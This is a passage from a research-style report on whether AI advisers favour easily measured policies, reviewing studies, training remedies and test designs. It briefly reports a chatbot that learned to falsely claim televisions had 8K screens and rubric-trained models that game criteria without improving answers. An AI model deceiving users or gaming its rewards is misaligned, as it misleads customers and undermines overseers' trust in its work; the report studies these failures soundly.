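This is the best evidence in these tests for something like a measurability bias, because injuries and nights spent indoors are easier to measure than belonging. But it does not show a clear preference for targeted over structural help, since the experts' favourites included skills training and peer support, which are both targeted. Urgency could also explain the pattern, because people have to survive this winter to benefit from a community project next year.

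GPT-4.1 had also written most of the scenarios and options itself, starting from a Barcelona scenario that the researchers wrote with experts. Le Coz and colleagues argue that this isn't circular because writing options and choosing among them are different tasks. They also had people review the scenarios, but some options were still described more precisely than others. In one Barcelona scenario, a charity advises on how to spend 24 million euros. The description of the container-home option specifies 92 units of 30 square metres each, while the description of the option to buy ordinary flats doesn't give the number of homes. A model might have chosen the containers because the other option lacked this figure.

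The researchers also tested Granite 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Mini, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. Apart from Granite, the smallest open model, any two models made the same top choice in roughly 70% to 80% of scenarios, so GPT-4.1's choices were not unusual for a model of its time. When asked to consider local conditions in Johannesburg, the four non-GPT models made choices closer to those of the main local expert.

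### A two-month simulation

Le Coz and colleagues also simulated the effects of three Barcelona decisions on which GPT-4.1 and an expert disagreed. Each simulation followed 80 people for two months and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the needs of the homeless people among them were met. The table shows the change in the average score compared with no policy.

| Scenario and chooser | Physical needs | Safety | Belonging | Self-esteem |
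|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4.1 | +0.019 | +0.032 | +0.021 | +0.037 |
| 1, expert | −0.004 | +0.026 | −0.036 | +0.027 |
| 3, GPT-4.1 | +0.012 | +0.031 | +0.012 | +0.036 |
| 3, expert | +0.011 | +0.030 | +0.009 | +0.035 |
| 5, GPT-4.1 | +0.014 | +0.031 | +0.014 | +0.038 |
| 5, expert | +0.002 | +0.029 | −0.016 | +0.033 |

GPT-4.1's choices did slightly better than the experts' on every measure, even belonging, which the experts had tended to favour. But the simulation is a poor test of long-term policies because it ends after two months, before most new housing could open. Also, DeepSeek-R1 determined each policy's effects by adjusting numbers for how well certain actions meet certain needs, and it could change each number by no more than 0.03.

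The simulated homeless people could take 11 actions, including begging, going to hospital and sleeping on the street, but they could not move into a flat. Only visiting a reception centre met the need for shelter, and no action met the need for family. The simulation could have represented a policy that produced permanent homes only as a slight improvement to one of these actions.

Even without a policy, the homeless people scored about 0.96 for safety, a category that includes employment and financial security. That score is implausibly high and leaves little room for improvement. All six policies raised it by almost the same amount, so the results give little reason to prefer either GPT-4.1's choices or the expert's.

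### Long-term strategy and moral dilemmas

Models giving business advice leaned the other way. *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona, which tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in about 15,000 simulations. Each model had to choose between two strategies, such as long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to assist workers or to replace them.

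The models' choices usually clustered around the same answer across different companies, favouring the long term and assisting workers, which suggests they weren't responding to each company's circumstances. In many cases the preference persisted when the researchers reworded the question or asked for the pros and cons first. The researchers attribute this to training text in which some business terms have better associations than others.

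A preference for the long term is the opposite of what a measurability bias would normally produce, since short-term results are easier to count. But "long-term growth" is an attractive phrase, and choosing it in a hypothetical case has no consequences. A model could favour the phrase in questions about business strategy and still recommend a car park that opens this winter over flats that open in six years.

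*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which the psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 13 moral dilemmas to 285 people and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models favoured inaction more than the human participants did, even where acting might help more people. They were also more likely to answer "no" than "yes" to logically equivalent questions, so rephrasing a question could reverse the advice.

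These habits could lead a model to advise against structural reform. If a council asks whether to legalise apartments on streets reserved for houses, both inaction and "no" mean keeping the present rule. But the same habits would also lead it to advise against opening a car park. They can't explain a preference between two new policies when doing nothing is not an option, as in the homelessness test.

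The psychologists traced the bias to fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Llama 3.1 showed the bias after fine-tuning but not after its initial training on text. Maier argues that developers can't detect such biases just by asking people whether they like a model's answers. That method could also miss a bias towards easily measured programmes, because each recommendation may look sensible on its own.

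### Showing a model a risk score

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, came closest to varying measurability. They gave eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, ten pairs of households from homelessness records in St Louis. For each pair, the model had to choose which household got a place in long-term supported housing and which went to an emergency shelter. In some runs the model received only facts such as income and family size, while in others it also received predictions of how likely each household was to need help again within two years.

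With the facts alone, the models didn't consistently favour either the higher-risk or the lower-risk household. With the predictions alone, seven of the eight favoured the lower-risk household, and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the higher-risk one. Adding the predictions to the facts moved all but one of the models towards the preference they had shown with predictions alone. A similar experiment also found that predictions made people's preferences clearer.

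A measured quantity can therefore change a model's decision about the same households. The prediction is new and relevant information that may be sensible to use, so this isn't necessarily a bias. The predictions were also given in words (low, medium or high), so the experiment doesn't test whether models prefer numbers. It is also about who should get help, rather than which intervention to fund, which is the choice a measurability bias concerns.

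Pokharel and colleagues also had two small models rank hundreds of real households by need, running each model twice on the same records. Correlations between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, ranged from 0.13 to 0.25 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.03 to 0.48 for a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters. The models' rankings also had little relation to the scoring systems that homelessness services in St Louis use. We can infer little about the best current models from ones this small, but the inconsistency between runs shows why a single answer is weak evidence of a model's priorities.

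### Dividing a national budget

A budget is more informative than a single choice because it shows how much a model would give to each purpose. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas, split into 72 smaller categories. They ran each model six times per country in April 2026, which produced 48 budgets.

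The researchers had expected the models to give housing too little. Compared with typical European spending, the models gave housing about four times as much and pensions about a third as much. For comparison, the second column of the table shows the share each area would get if a model divided the money equally among the 72 categories.

| Area | Equal split | Average of the models | Typical actual share |
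|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 6.9% | About 15% | 40–45% |
| Health | 15.3% | About 19% | 25–30% |
| Children and family | 8.3% | About 6% | 8–10% |
| Employment | 9.7% | About 11% | 5–6% |
| Housing and homelessness | 9.7% | 8–9% | 1–3% |

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models reflect public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. That is plausible, but the list of categories may explain much of the result. For pensions, health and housing, the models' average lies between the actual share and the share each would get from an equal split across categories. GPT-4o gave pensions only about 8%, close to the 6.9% from an equal split. It might have given pensions more if the researchers had divided them into ten categories instead of five.

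The comparison with actual spending also exaggerates the gap, because the reference shares for pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing add up to about 94%, while the models also had to fund education, justice, the environment and other areas. If those other areas took a quarter of the money and the rest was divided in the actual proportions, pensions would get about 32%. Some of the gap is real, since even Claude, which gave pensions the most, allocated them only 26% in Spain and 20% in Germany.

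A gap also doesn't show that a budget is bad. Governments owe pensions to people who have already earned them, but the models were dividing the money from scratch. The instructions mentioned a housing crisis in Spain and housing shortages in German cities, so extra money for housing was a reasonable response. But they also mentioned ageing populations in both countries, which makes the low figure for pensions harder to defend.

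If anything, these budgets are weak evidence against a measurability bias. A government can count its pensioners and the money they receive almost exactly, yet pensions lost the most. The budgets don't show a preference for structural policies either, because money for housing could pay for either shelters or new flats.

The models also differed in how they justified their budgets. GPT-4o used the word "billion" about 400 times for each country, often to state what a given sum would ensure. Claude and DeepSeek-V3 wrote more about programmes and their aims. GPT-4o's figures measure government spending rather than its effects on people, so they don't show that the model gave more weight to measurable results.

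Some budgets varied too much between runs to rely on. Across six runs, DeepSeek-V3 allocated between 7% and 24% of the Spanish budget to health. A ministry that asked only once could have mistaken one of these figures for the model's usual answer.

### Listing and choosing

The table compares the tests. The last column shows only whether each result is what one would expect from an adviser that prefers countable effects.

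| Test | Models | Lean | Expected from a measurability bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental problems | Four chatbots, up to Claude 2 | Incremental policies | Unclear |
| Preventing road accidents | ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 | Changes to the wider system | No |
| Chinese social security | DeepSeek-R1 | Systemic reform | No |
| Chinese social security | GPT-4o | Relief of symptoms | Partly |
| Homelessness policies | GPT-4.1 | Immediate physical safety | Yes |
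| Business strategy | Seven models, including GPT-5 | The long term | No |
| Moral dilemmas | Four models, including GPT-4o | Inaction | Unclear |
| National budgets | Four models, including Grok-4 | Less for pensions, more for housing | No |

Models seem to readily include structural options in a list but sometimes pass over them when they can choose only one. This could happen without any bias. Suppose a model lists nine structural changes to roads, vehicles and laws, along with one targeted training course for drivers. If the course is the best value for money, it would be the best single choice even though most of the list is structural.

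The pattern also rests on comparing different subjects. Nobody in these studies asked a model to list solutions to a problem and then choose one. Oguz used the same accidents for all three questions, but the later questions were about responsibility, not about which measure to fund. The strategy test forced a choice, but the answers did not lean towards the short term.

GPT-4o appears in four of the tests, and its results don't suggest a general preference for or against structural policies. Its advice on road safety was mostly system-wide, but its advice on Chinese social care addressed symptoms. It favoured inaction in moral dilemmas, yet its budgets would have cut pensions by about four-fifths. The subject and form of the question seem to matter at least as much as any fixed tendency in the model.

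Few studies have repeated these tests on newer models. Earth Hero's exercise is informal, and the strategy study, which included GPT-5, covers business rather than public policy. The budget study is from April 2026 but used several models that were already old. No one seems to have published a repeat of the homelessness test on the models in use in December 2026, so the lean towards immediate safety that it found may no longer hold.

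### Rival explanations

Fashionable ideas in the training text explain several of these results better than measurability does. This explanation fits the preference for long-term strategy, the attention to housing, and the finding in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) that models asked for advice in several fields repeatedly ranked AI options first. But fashion could lead a model to recommend either structural reform, if its training text praises "systems thinking", or whatever has the most trials, if the text praises "evidence-based" programmes.

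Caution would explain the homelessness test results well, because a guarded car park protects people from immediate harm. It may also explain why the early chatbots avoided radical environmental policies. But it explains DeepSeek-R1's social security proposals poorly, because they carried more risk than those of the human researchers.

A preference for the status quo can explain incremental environmental advice and inaction in moral dilemmas, but not the budgets, which differed drastically from what governments spend. In the homelessness test, every option was a new policy, so the status quo wasn't available.

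Changes in wording could reverse models' answers to moral dilemmas, and a question about blame drew a narrower answer than one about prevention. Training models on people's ratings may make them more sensitive to wording, since *Greener Than Humans?* cites earlier evidence that people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. But wording can't fully explain the models' preferences, because those in the strategy study often survived rewording.

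These explanations can all be partly true, and a measurability bias could exist alongside them. GPT-4.1's choice of the car park is consistent with several of them.

Two other studies isolate factors that most policy tests combine. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) had models vote on policies such as a higher minimum wage and score the short-term and long-term benefits of each vote separately. One version used five-year intervals up to 30 years. This shows how a model judges future benefits, but a distant effect can still be easy to measure, such as the number of homes in a city in 2050. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* includes an experiment that changes only a job's title and asks the model to estimate the salary, so any difference in the estimates must come from the title.

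None of the policy tests changed only how easily benefits could be measured. A decisive test would describe the same car park twice, with the same expected benefits, and change only how easily the council could count those benefits.

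## Changing what the adviser is trained or told to optimise

If a language model favours easily measured interventions, its developers could try to correct this through training or instructions. Researchers have tested several methods on related problems, such as advice that pleases people at first but disappoints them later. None of these studies tested for a bias towards easily measured interventions, so any claim that the methods would reduce it is an inference.

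### What training can check

Reinforcement learning, which uses scores to shape a model's answers, works best when a computer can check those answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which the score is 1 if the output matches a known correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. A developer can check a sum or a program's output this way, but a recommendation to rezone a city has no known correct answer.

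For questions like that, developers rely on ratings from people, AI judges or reward models. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that raters mostly assess a conversation as soon as it ends, although the value of advice depends on what happens when someone acts on it. A rater can see at once that an answer about a car park is clear and well referenced, but new flats might not open for six years.

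That much is well documented, but the idea that either kind of training makes models prefer countable interventions is a conjecture. Training on checkable answers might lead a model to look for definite results even when it gives policy advice. Training on one task can affect others. When Liang and colleagues trained a small model only on shopping advice, its accuracy on unrelated tests changed. But DeepSeek-R1, which was trained heavily on maths and coding problems with checkable answers, gave more structural advice on Chinese social security than GPT-4o did. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence against the conjecture. The earlier suggestion that the adviser might pick up raters' liking for figures is also a conjecture.

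### Giving credit for unmeasured effects

Developers can replace a rater's overall impression with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is their share of the total weight. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, explains that dividing quality into criteria makes reinforcement learning possible where no automatic check exists. A rubric for council advice could require the adviser to estimate unmeasured effects and explain whether they change the recommendation.

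Suppose this criterion is weighted 4 and three easier ones (a cost per person, a timetable and a cited study) are weighted 2 each. An answer that ignores unmeasured effects can still score 6 out of 10. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness, since a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Developers could instead group criteria and give credit only if an answer meets every criterion in a group. For example, the council's developer could give no credit for a cost per person unless the answer also dealt with the benefits the figure leaves out.

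A model might also learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without giving better advice. In a medical experiment, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model trained on rubrics with the original model. AI judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubrics preferred the original on 78.4%. The rubrics rewarded answers for covering many points and did less to penalise factual errors, irrelevance and excessive length. A council adviser could learn to add a paragraph on unmeasured effects to every answer and still recommend the car park.

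*MetaRubric* (2026) partly addresses this problem by explicitly scoring the support for each point. It also tracks "vacuous credit", using a stronger model to check the answer for evidence. This check might catch an empty paragraph, but a judge will struggle to tell a sound estimate from one that merely sounds reasonable when nobody has measured the effect.

### Changing what AI judges care about

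A rubric also doesn't remove the biases of the judge that applies it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the true quality of the answer plus bias and random noise, so training can raise the score by increasing the bias without improving the answer.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to adjust an AI judge's preferences in *JudgeProfile*. They had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and specificity. Even when two judges preferred different answers, they agreed on which one had more of an attribute in 85.9% of the comparisons analysed. Much of their disagreement was therefore about which attributes matter.

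The researchers kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights for them from a set of preferred answers. This raised the judges' average agreement with the preferred answers in new pairs from 66.48% to 71.97%. For three of the four judges, reweighting did better than giving the judge a written rubric with the same six attributes. For the fourth, the two methods did almost equally well.

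A developer could add an attribute for stating effects as numbers and set its weight to zero. None of the 87 attributes is about numbers, so the study doesn't show whether this would work. It might achieve little if the judge still weighted specificity heavily, since answers with figures tend to be specific. Learned weights reproduce the tastes of whoever chose the preferred answers. For example, the preferred answers tended to be wordier in one dataset and less wordy in another. If the people choosing liked figures, reweighting to match their choices could make the bias worse.

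### Rating advice after its consequences

Liang and colleagues changed when the rating takes place. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer who wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with an 8K screen. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. In ordinary training, an evaluator rates the conversation once the customer has decided what to buy. In the new method, the evaluator learns whether the product met the customer's requirement before giving a rating. A larger language model played both the customer and the evaluator during training.

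As chatbots trained on immediate ratings, customers became more satisfied but their purchases got worse. One chatbot learned to claim falsely that televisions had 8K screens. The researchers then tested chatbots trained by each method on 200 people. In the table, a purchase counts as −1 if it lacks the required feature and up to 1 if it is the cheapest suitable product, and buying nothing counts as 0.

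| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The method works because a chatbot can make a customer too optimistic, but it can't change the simulated outcome by describing the product more favourably. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, since its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says.

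Those errors could still bias policy advice. Whether a television has an 8K screen can be looked up, but simulating the effects of a zoning code requires predicting what builders, landlords and tenants will do for a decade. If the simulation leaves out rents, every outcome shown to the evaluator will have the car park succeeding and the reform achieving little. Ratings based on the two-month Barcelona simulation, in which nobody could move into a flat, would probably have trained an adviser to undervalue permanent housing. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

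### Predicting late results from early ones

Real data can sometimes replace a simulation. The surrogate index combines several early outcomes into a prediction of a later one. Suppose a city wants to know how a new zoning code will affect homelessness in ten years, but has only three years of data on construction and rents. Records from other cities show that each extra 100 homes goes with 4 fewer homeless people ten years later, and each 1% fall in rents with 15 fewer. If the code has produced 500 extra homes and lowered rents by 2%, the index predicts

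5 × 4 + 2 × 15 = 50 fewer homeless people

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) show in *The Surrogate Index* that this method gives the right answer on average under three assumptions. The city must have a sound estimate of the code's effect on construction and rents. The link between early and late outcomes must be the same in this city as in the others. The third, called the surrogacy assumption, is that the code affects homelessness only through construction and rents.

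Surrogacy fails if, say, developers demolish cheap boarding houses to build the new flats, and this puts 60 people on the street without showing up in the figures for construction or average rents. The index then predicts that homelessness will fall by 50, but it rises by 10. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) warns that effects which bypass the early outcomes are common, and that checking for them directly requires data linking the policy to the late outcome.

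Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job programme in Riverside, California, that encouraged welfare recipients to take any job they could find. A randomised trial had followed the recipients for nine years, over which the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The researchers built the index from records in three other places, then tried to predict that figure from the early Riverside results alone.

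| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Prediction from the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With 18 months of data, the index was nearly right, while the early results alone overstated the programme's effect by more than 80%. An adviser that relied on those results would have overrated the programme, whose benefits came quickly and then faded. But the index's prediction depended heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the same data were consistent with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

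A surrogate index that works in one trial may not work in others, as *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) points out. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested the index on nine development trials lasting 5 to 20 years. It underestimated positive long-term effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, which the researchers attribute partly to early outcomes that the surveys had missed. They also found tentative evidence that the error was smaller for simpler interventions. If that is right, an adviser using the index would be fairer to slow interventions but might still undervalue complicated ones, including many structural reforms.

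The index can also overstate long-term effects. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) explains that early success may have attracted further investment in the past, and the index then counts the results of that investment as effects of the early success. For example, if cities that built more homes later opened more clinics as well, the index would overstate the effect of building homes alone.

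For a zoning code, the index gives results sooner but doesn't show whether the code caused any change in rents. It could also be a poor target for an optimiser, which might raise the number of new homes by subsidising holiday flats that no one lives in.

### The same option with and without numbers

Developers could also train an adviser on pairs of memos that differ only in format. One memo might state that a car park will move 30 people into homes, while the other describes the effect as "moderate" and includes a key that defines "moderate" as 30 people. Training would penalise the adviser for ranking the car park differently in the two memos.

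This would target quantification fixation but not measurability bias, because the effect is equally easy to measure in both memos. A pair aimed at measurability bias would differ only in how easily the council could count the benefits, as in the decisive test proposed earlier. The adviser should value the option equally in both memos, unless the council has said it needs results it can count.

The main danger is teaching the adviser to ignore evidence. If the memo without numbers leaves out information, a good adviser should be less confident about it. The training would also need pairs in which one figure comes from a better study, so the adviser is right to change its recommendation.

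### Allowing for what the objective leaves out

An optimiser needs an explicit objective, but its designers can build in uncertainty about how much the missing outcomes matter. In the earlier example of a council with ten units of money, the true value of a budget was 2√m + 3√u, where m was spending on the measured programme and u was spending on the unmeasured one. Suppose the adviser thinks the weight on √u is equally likely to be 0 or 3. It does best on average by using a weight of 1.5, so it recommends spending 6.4 units on the measured programme and 3.6 on the unmeasured one.

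| True weight on √u | Value if the adviser ignores u | Value if it is uncertain | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.32 | 10.75 | 11.40 |
| 0 | 6.32 | 5.06 | 6.32 |

Making the adviser uncertain about u's weight removes most of the loss if u is valuable, but causes a 20% loss if u is worthless. It also gives the adviser a reason to ask, since learning the true weight before spending would raise the expected value by about 12%. But somebody has to choose the probabilities and, as with the fixes proved in theory, somebody has to think of u first.

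Building the council's priorities into training, for instance by penalising an adviser more for overlooking a good reform than for recommending a bad one, may backfire. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in systems trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, where missing a case is much worse than a false alarm. One system's training gave pneumonia 99 times the weight of other conditions. The other was trained without weights, and the researchers adjusted its predictions afterwards to reflect the same priority. Even on the weighted measure of error, the system trained without weights had an average error 6.96% lower.

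They explain this by separating what a system learns from how it uses that knowledge. With weights of 99 to 1, the best output is 92% for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for a patient with a 50% chance, so learning to tell these patients apart does little to improve the system's training score. Weighted training also gave higher error in their other tests, on several chest conditions and two sets of everyday images, although it often had little or no effect on the final classifications.

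The result comes from image classifiers and may not hold for language models that give policy advice. If it does hold, developers should train an adviser to estimate the effects of reforms and programmes as accurately as possible, then let the council apply its own priorities to the estimates. Cao and colleagues similarly kept their judges' comparisons unchanged and adjusted only the weights.

### Telling a model to think long term

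Changing a model's instructions is easier than retraining it. *From Delegates to Trustees* tested the effect of asking models to consider people's long-term interests. Four models cast votes on behalf of 100 invented Americans. As a "delegate", each model predicted how the person would vote. As a "trustee", it estimated how each vote would affect the person's welfare over time, and the researchers calculated a vote from these estimates.

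When the researchers gave most weight to the long term, average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Restricting emissions is a structural policy with slow and widely spread benefits, so changing the weighting can evidently move a model towards such policies. Votes generally moved towards expert opinion on issues where experts largely agree, with some exceptions for the smallest GPT model.

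On contested issues such as the minimum wage and immigration, votes moved towards what each model recommended when it was not representing anyone. The table shows how often votes matched those recommendations.

| Model | As delegate | As trustee, weighted to the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

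The shift was largest for invented Republicans, whose votes on contested issues matched the models' views 19% of the time under the delegate approach and nearly 62% under the trustee approach. On one of these issues, whether the government should pay for or provide housing for homeless people, agreement with GPT-4o's own view rose from 64% to 100%.

The models' own views also matched expert opinion on every issue where experts agreed. The improvement on those issues may therefore be the same drift towards the models' opinions, which happened to be well founded. If a council told an adviser to focus on the long term, the adviser might give less weight to quick results, but the model's political views could influence its advice instead. The study also used invented voters, so it can't show whether real people would want a model to judge their interests for them.

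### Recommending reform everywhere

Any of these remedies could overcorrect. In the earlier comparison of a well-measured programme with a reform, the adjusted estimates were 5.8 units of benefit per $1,000 for the programme and 3.3 for the reform. If training in effect added 3 units to the estimate for every structural option, the adviser would choose the reform and lose 43% of the benefit. A rubric that gave credit for recommending systemic change could easily create such a bonus, and so could raters who are more impressed by proposals to address root causes than by proposals to distribute bednets.

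To avoid this, the training cases should include many in which the well-measured option is better. To separate measurability from structure, they should also include structural interventions that are easy to evaluate, such as tobacco taxes, and non-structural ones that are hard to evaluate, such as mentoring schemes. Otherwise the adviser could learn to prefer anything that sounds structural and still undervalue mentoring.

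Invented cases would make this easier because their designers can set how much the true effects vary and how noisy each study is. The shrinkage formula then gives a correct answer that a computer can check, which real policy questions lack. A model might learn to solve these exercises and still misjudge a real council memo, where nobody has specified how noisy the studies are.

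## Testing an adviser and using its advice

No published test seems able to settle whether a particular AI adviser has a measurability bias, but researchers could build one from existing methods. The untried design proposed below combines the random swap of numbers and words that Chang and colleagues used on people with a way of inferring a language model's priorities from its choices.

### A crossed test

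Each scenario is a short memo that presents a council with a choice between a targeted option, such as a supervised car park, and a structural one, such as conversion grants. Both options have the same expected effect and the same range of possible results. A key translates words into numbers ("moderate" means 30 people housed), so both forms carry the same information. The tester randomly assigns each scenario to one of four versions.

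The table gives invented results for two advisers, as the share of memos in which each picks the targeted option.

| Version of the memo | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers for both options | 50% | 65% |
| Words for both options | 50% | 65% |
| Number for the targeted option only | 60% | 65% |
| Number for the structural option only | 40% | 65% |

Adviser A favours whichever option has a number, while Adviser B favours targeted help however the memo describes it. Counting how often each adviser picks the targeted option would not reveal A's bias, because A picks it half the time overall.

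Neither pattern is quite a measurability bias, since an effect described in words may still be easy to count. A further set of memos would therefore give numbers for both options and differ in only one sentence. In one version, staff can count the people housed within a year, while in the other, nobody will ever be able to tell whom the scheme housed. The council states that it wants to house the most people and doesn't need to report results. If the adviser still prefers the countable option, it has the bias. As with the training cases, some memos should cover tobacco taxes and mentoring, so that the measurable option isn't always the targeted one.

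An adviser could reasonably distrust a figure that nobody can check, so the memo should attribute both estimates to equally good studies in other cities and give them the same margin of error. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) finds that verbal probabilities affect people's decisions even when people understand which number is meant, because words feel more ambiguous. A version with a numerical range ("20 to 40 people") would therefore help to separate a liking for numbers from a dislike of vagueness.

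Language models can also favour an option because of its position. *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), cites an experiment in which GPT-4 picked the same position up to 92% of the time. The tester should run every memo with the options in both orders and average the results.

### Missing evidence and missing pilots

Testing for two other errors requires separate memos. One error is counting missing evidence as zero. To test for it, a tester could adapt the earlier comparison between a programme worth 5 units per $1,000 and conversion grants with 4 units of measured benefit and about 2 unmeasured units from their effect on other people's rents. In one version, the memo reports what similar schemes achieved, so the grants are better. In the other, a good study finds that the grants have no effect on other people's rents, so the programme is better.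 An adviser that picks the programme both times is probably treating the unmeasured benefit as zero.

Some memos should include an unmeasured harm, so that an adviser can't pass by always choosing the option with the least evidence. For example, if the grants have a measured benefit of 6 but similar schemes did 2 units of damage elsewhere, the programme is better.

The other error is failing to recommend measurement when it would be worth the cost. To test for this, an evaluator could reuse the earlier case in which a pilot was worth up to $1.37 million. The evaluator would give the adviser a memo that includes the pilot's cost, $300,000, and ask only what the council should do. A second memo would be the same except that the reform could never do better than the programme, so the pilot would be a waste of money. A good adviser would propose the pilot only in the first case.

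### How many scenarios?

Testers usually aim for 80% power, meaning a four in five chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes free software that does this calculation for language models. For two versions of a memo, at the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of scenarios needed for each version is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

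where p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing a given option in each version.

| Shift in choice | Scenarios per version |
|---|---|
| 33.0% to 51.6%, as in the hotel experiment | 107 |
| 75.0% to 84.1%, as in the parks experiment | 305 |
| 40% to 45% | 1,531 |

A few hundred scenarios would therefore be enough to detect a bias as large as the one people showed with hotels, but too few to detect one of 5 percentage points. Finding no shift in a small test would be weak evidence that the adviser is unbiased.

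Researchers can give a language model without memory both versions of the same scenario in separate conversations, whereas a person would notice the repetition. Using each scenario twice can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose the choice changes in 30% of scenarios, with 24.3% switching towards the option with the number and 5.7% switching away. The overall shift is again 18.6 points, but the test needs only about 66 scenarios instead of 214.

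If we write ten scenarios and run each one 20 times, we will learn a lot about those ten memos but very little about advisers' choices in general. An adviser might pick the car park in 19 of 20 runs of one memo because of some other detail in it, such as a mention of cold weather.

Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by the design effect,

1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same scenario. With 20 runs and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 16.2, so 200 answers from ten scenarios are worth only about 12 independent ones. Even a million runs of each would not be worth more than 12.5. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from 1 repeat to 20 raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365.

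A study's conclusion can depend on its unit of analysis. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested whether having models first restate every number in a question would reduce anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Anchoring fell on all five questions, and the effect was clearly significant when the researchers pooled the results. When they treated the five questions as the sample, the effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.057), and they described it as not yet established.

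### Why not just ask the model?

The reason a language model gives for a choice often differs from the one that best explains it, so a council would learn little by asking its adviser whether it chose the car park because the results are easy to count.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested four families of fairly small models, including GPT-5-mini. Each model chose between two options that scored low, medium or high on four attributes, then named the attribute that had mattered most. For policies, the attributes were effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation. The researchers used 400 problems in each subject to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute, with the formula

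log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here p is the chance of choosing option A, each d is A's lead over B on one attribute, and each β is the weight on that attribute. On new problems, these weights correctly predicted 80% of the models' choices. The models named the attribute with the most influence, according to the weights, only 61% of the time (70% for policies).

Some of these mismatches occurred when two attributes were nearly tied. Where one attribute was clearly ahead, the mismatch rate fell to 11%. But when the inferred weights disagreed with the stated reason, the weights were usually the better guide. In 314 such cases, hiding the inferred attribute changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for hiding the attribute the model had named.

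The same method could estimate how much an adviser values measurability. Suppose a tester varies the number of people housed and whether the council can count them, and estimates a weight of 0.05 for each person housed and 0.75 for a countable result. The adviser is then treating a countable result as worth 15 extra people housed, whatever reasons it gives.

Varying the size of the effect would also show how a number affects the adviser's choices. The adviser might favour any option with a figure by the same amount, so that "houses 5 people" helps the car park as much as "houses 50 people". Or it might give more weight to the size of an effect when the memo states it as a number. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, show that a model's choices can shift without the change in weights that accompanies the shift in people. They gave 12 models a choice between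 standard and premium products, with cues such as whether the purchase was a treat or a routine replacement. The cues shifted every model's choices in the same direction as people's. But in only 26% of combinations of model and cue did the model become both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory of human choice predicts.

### What existing benchmarks reward

Tests of policy advice more often compare a model's answer with an official one. Edwards and colleagues compiled a dataset of recommendations from British and American reports. AI judges rated from 1 to 3 how closely the facts in each draft matched the human recommendation. Experts also rated fluency, coherence and relevance to the evidence, and said whether the recommendation was "actionable", but nobody assessed how much good it would do.

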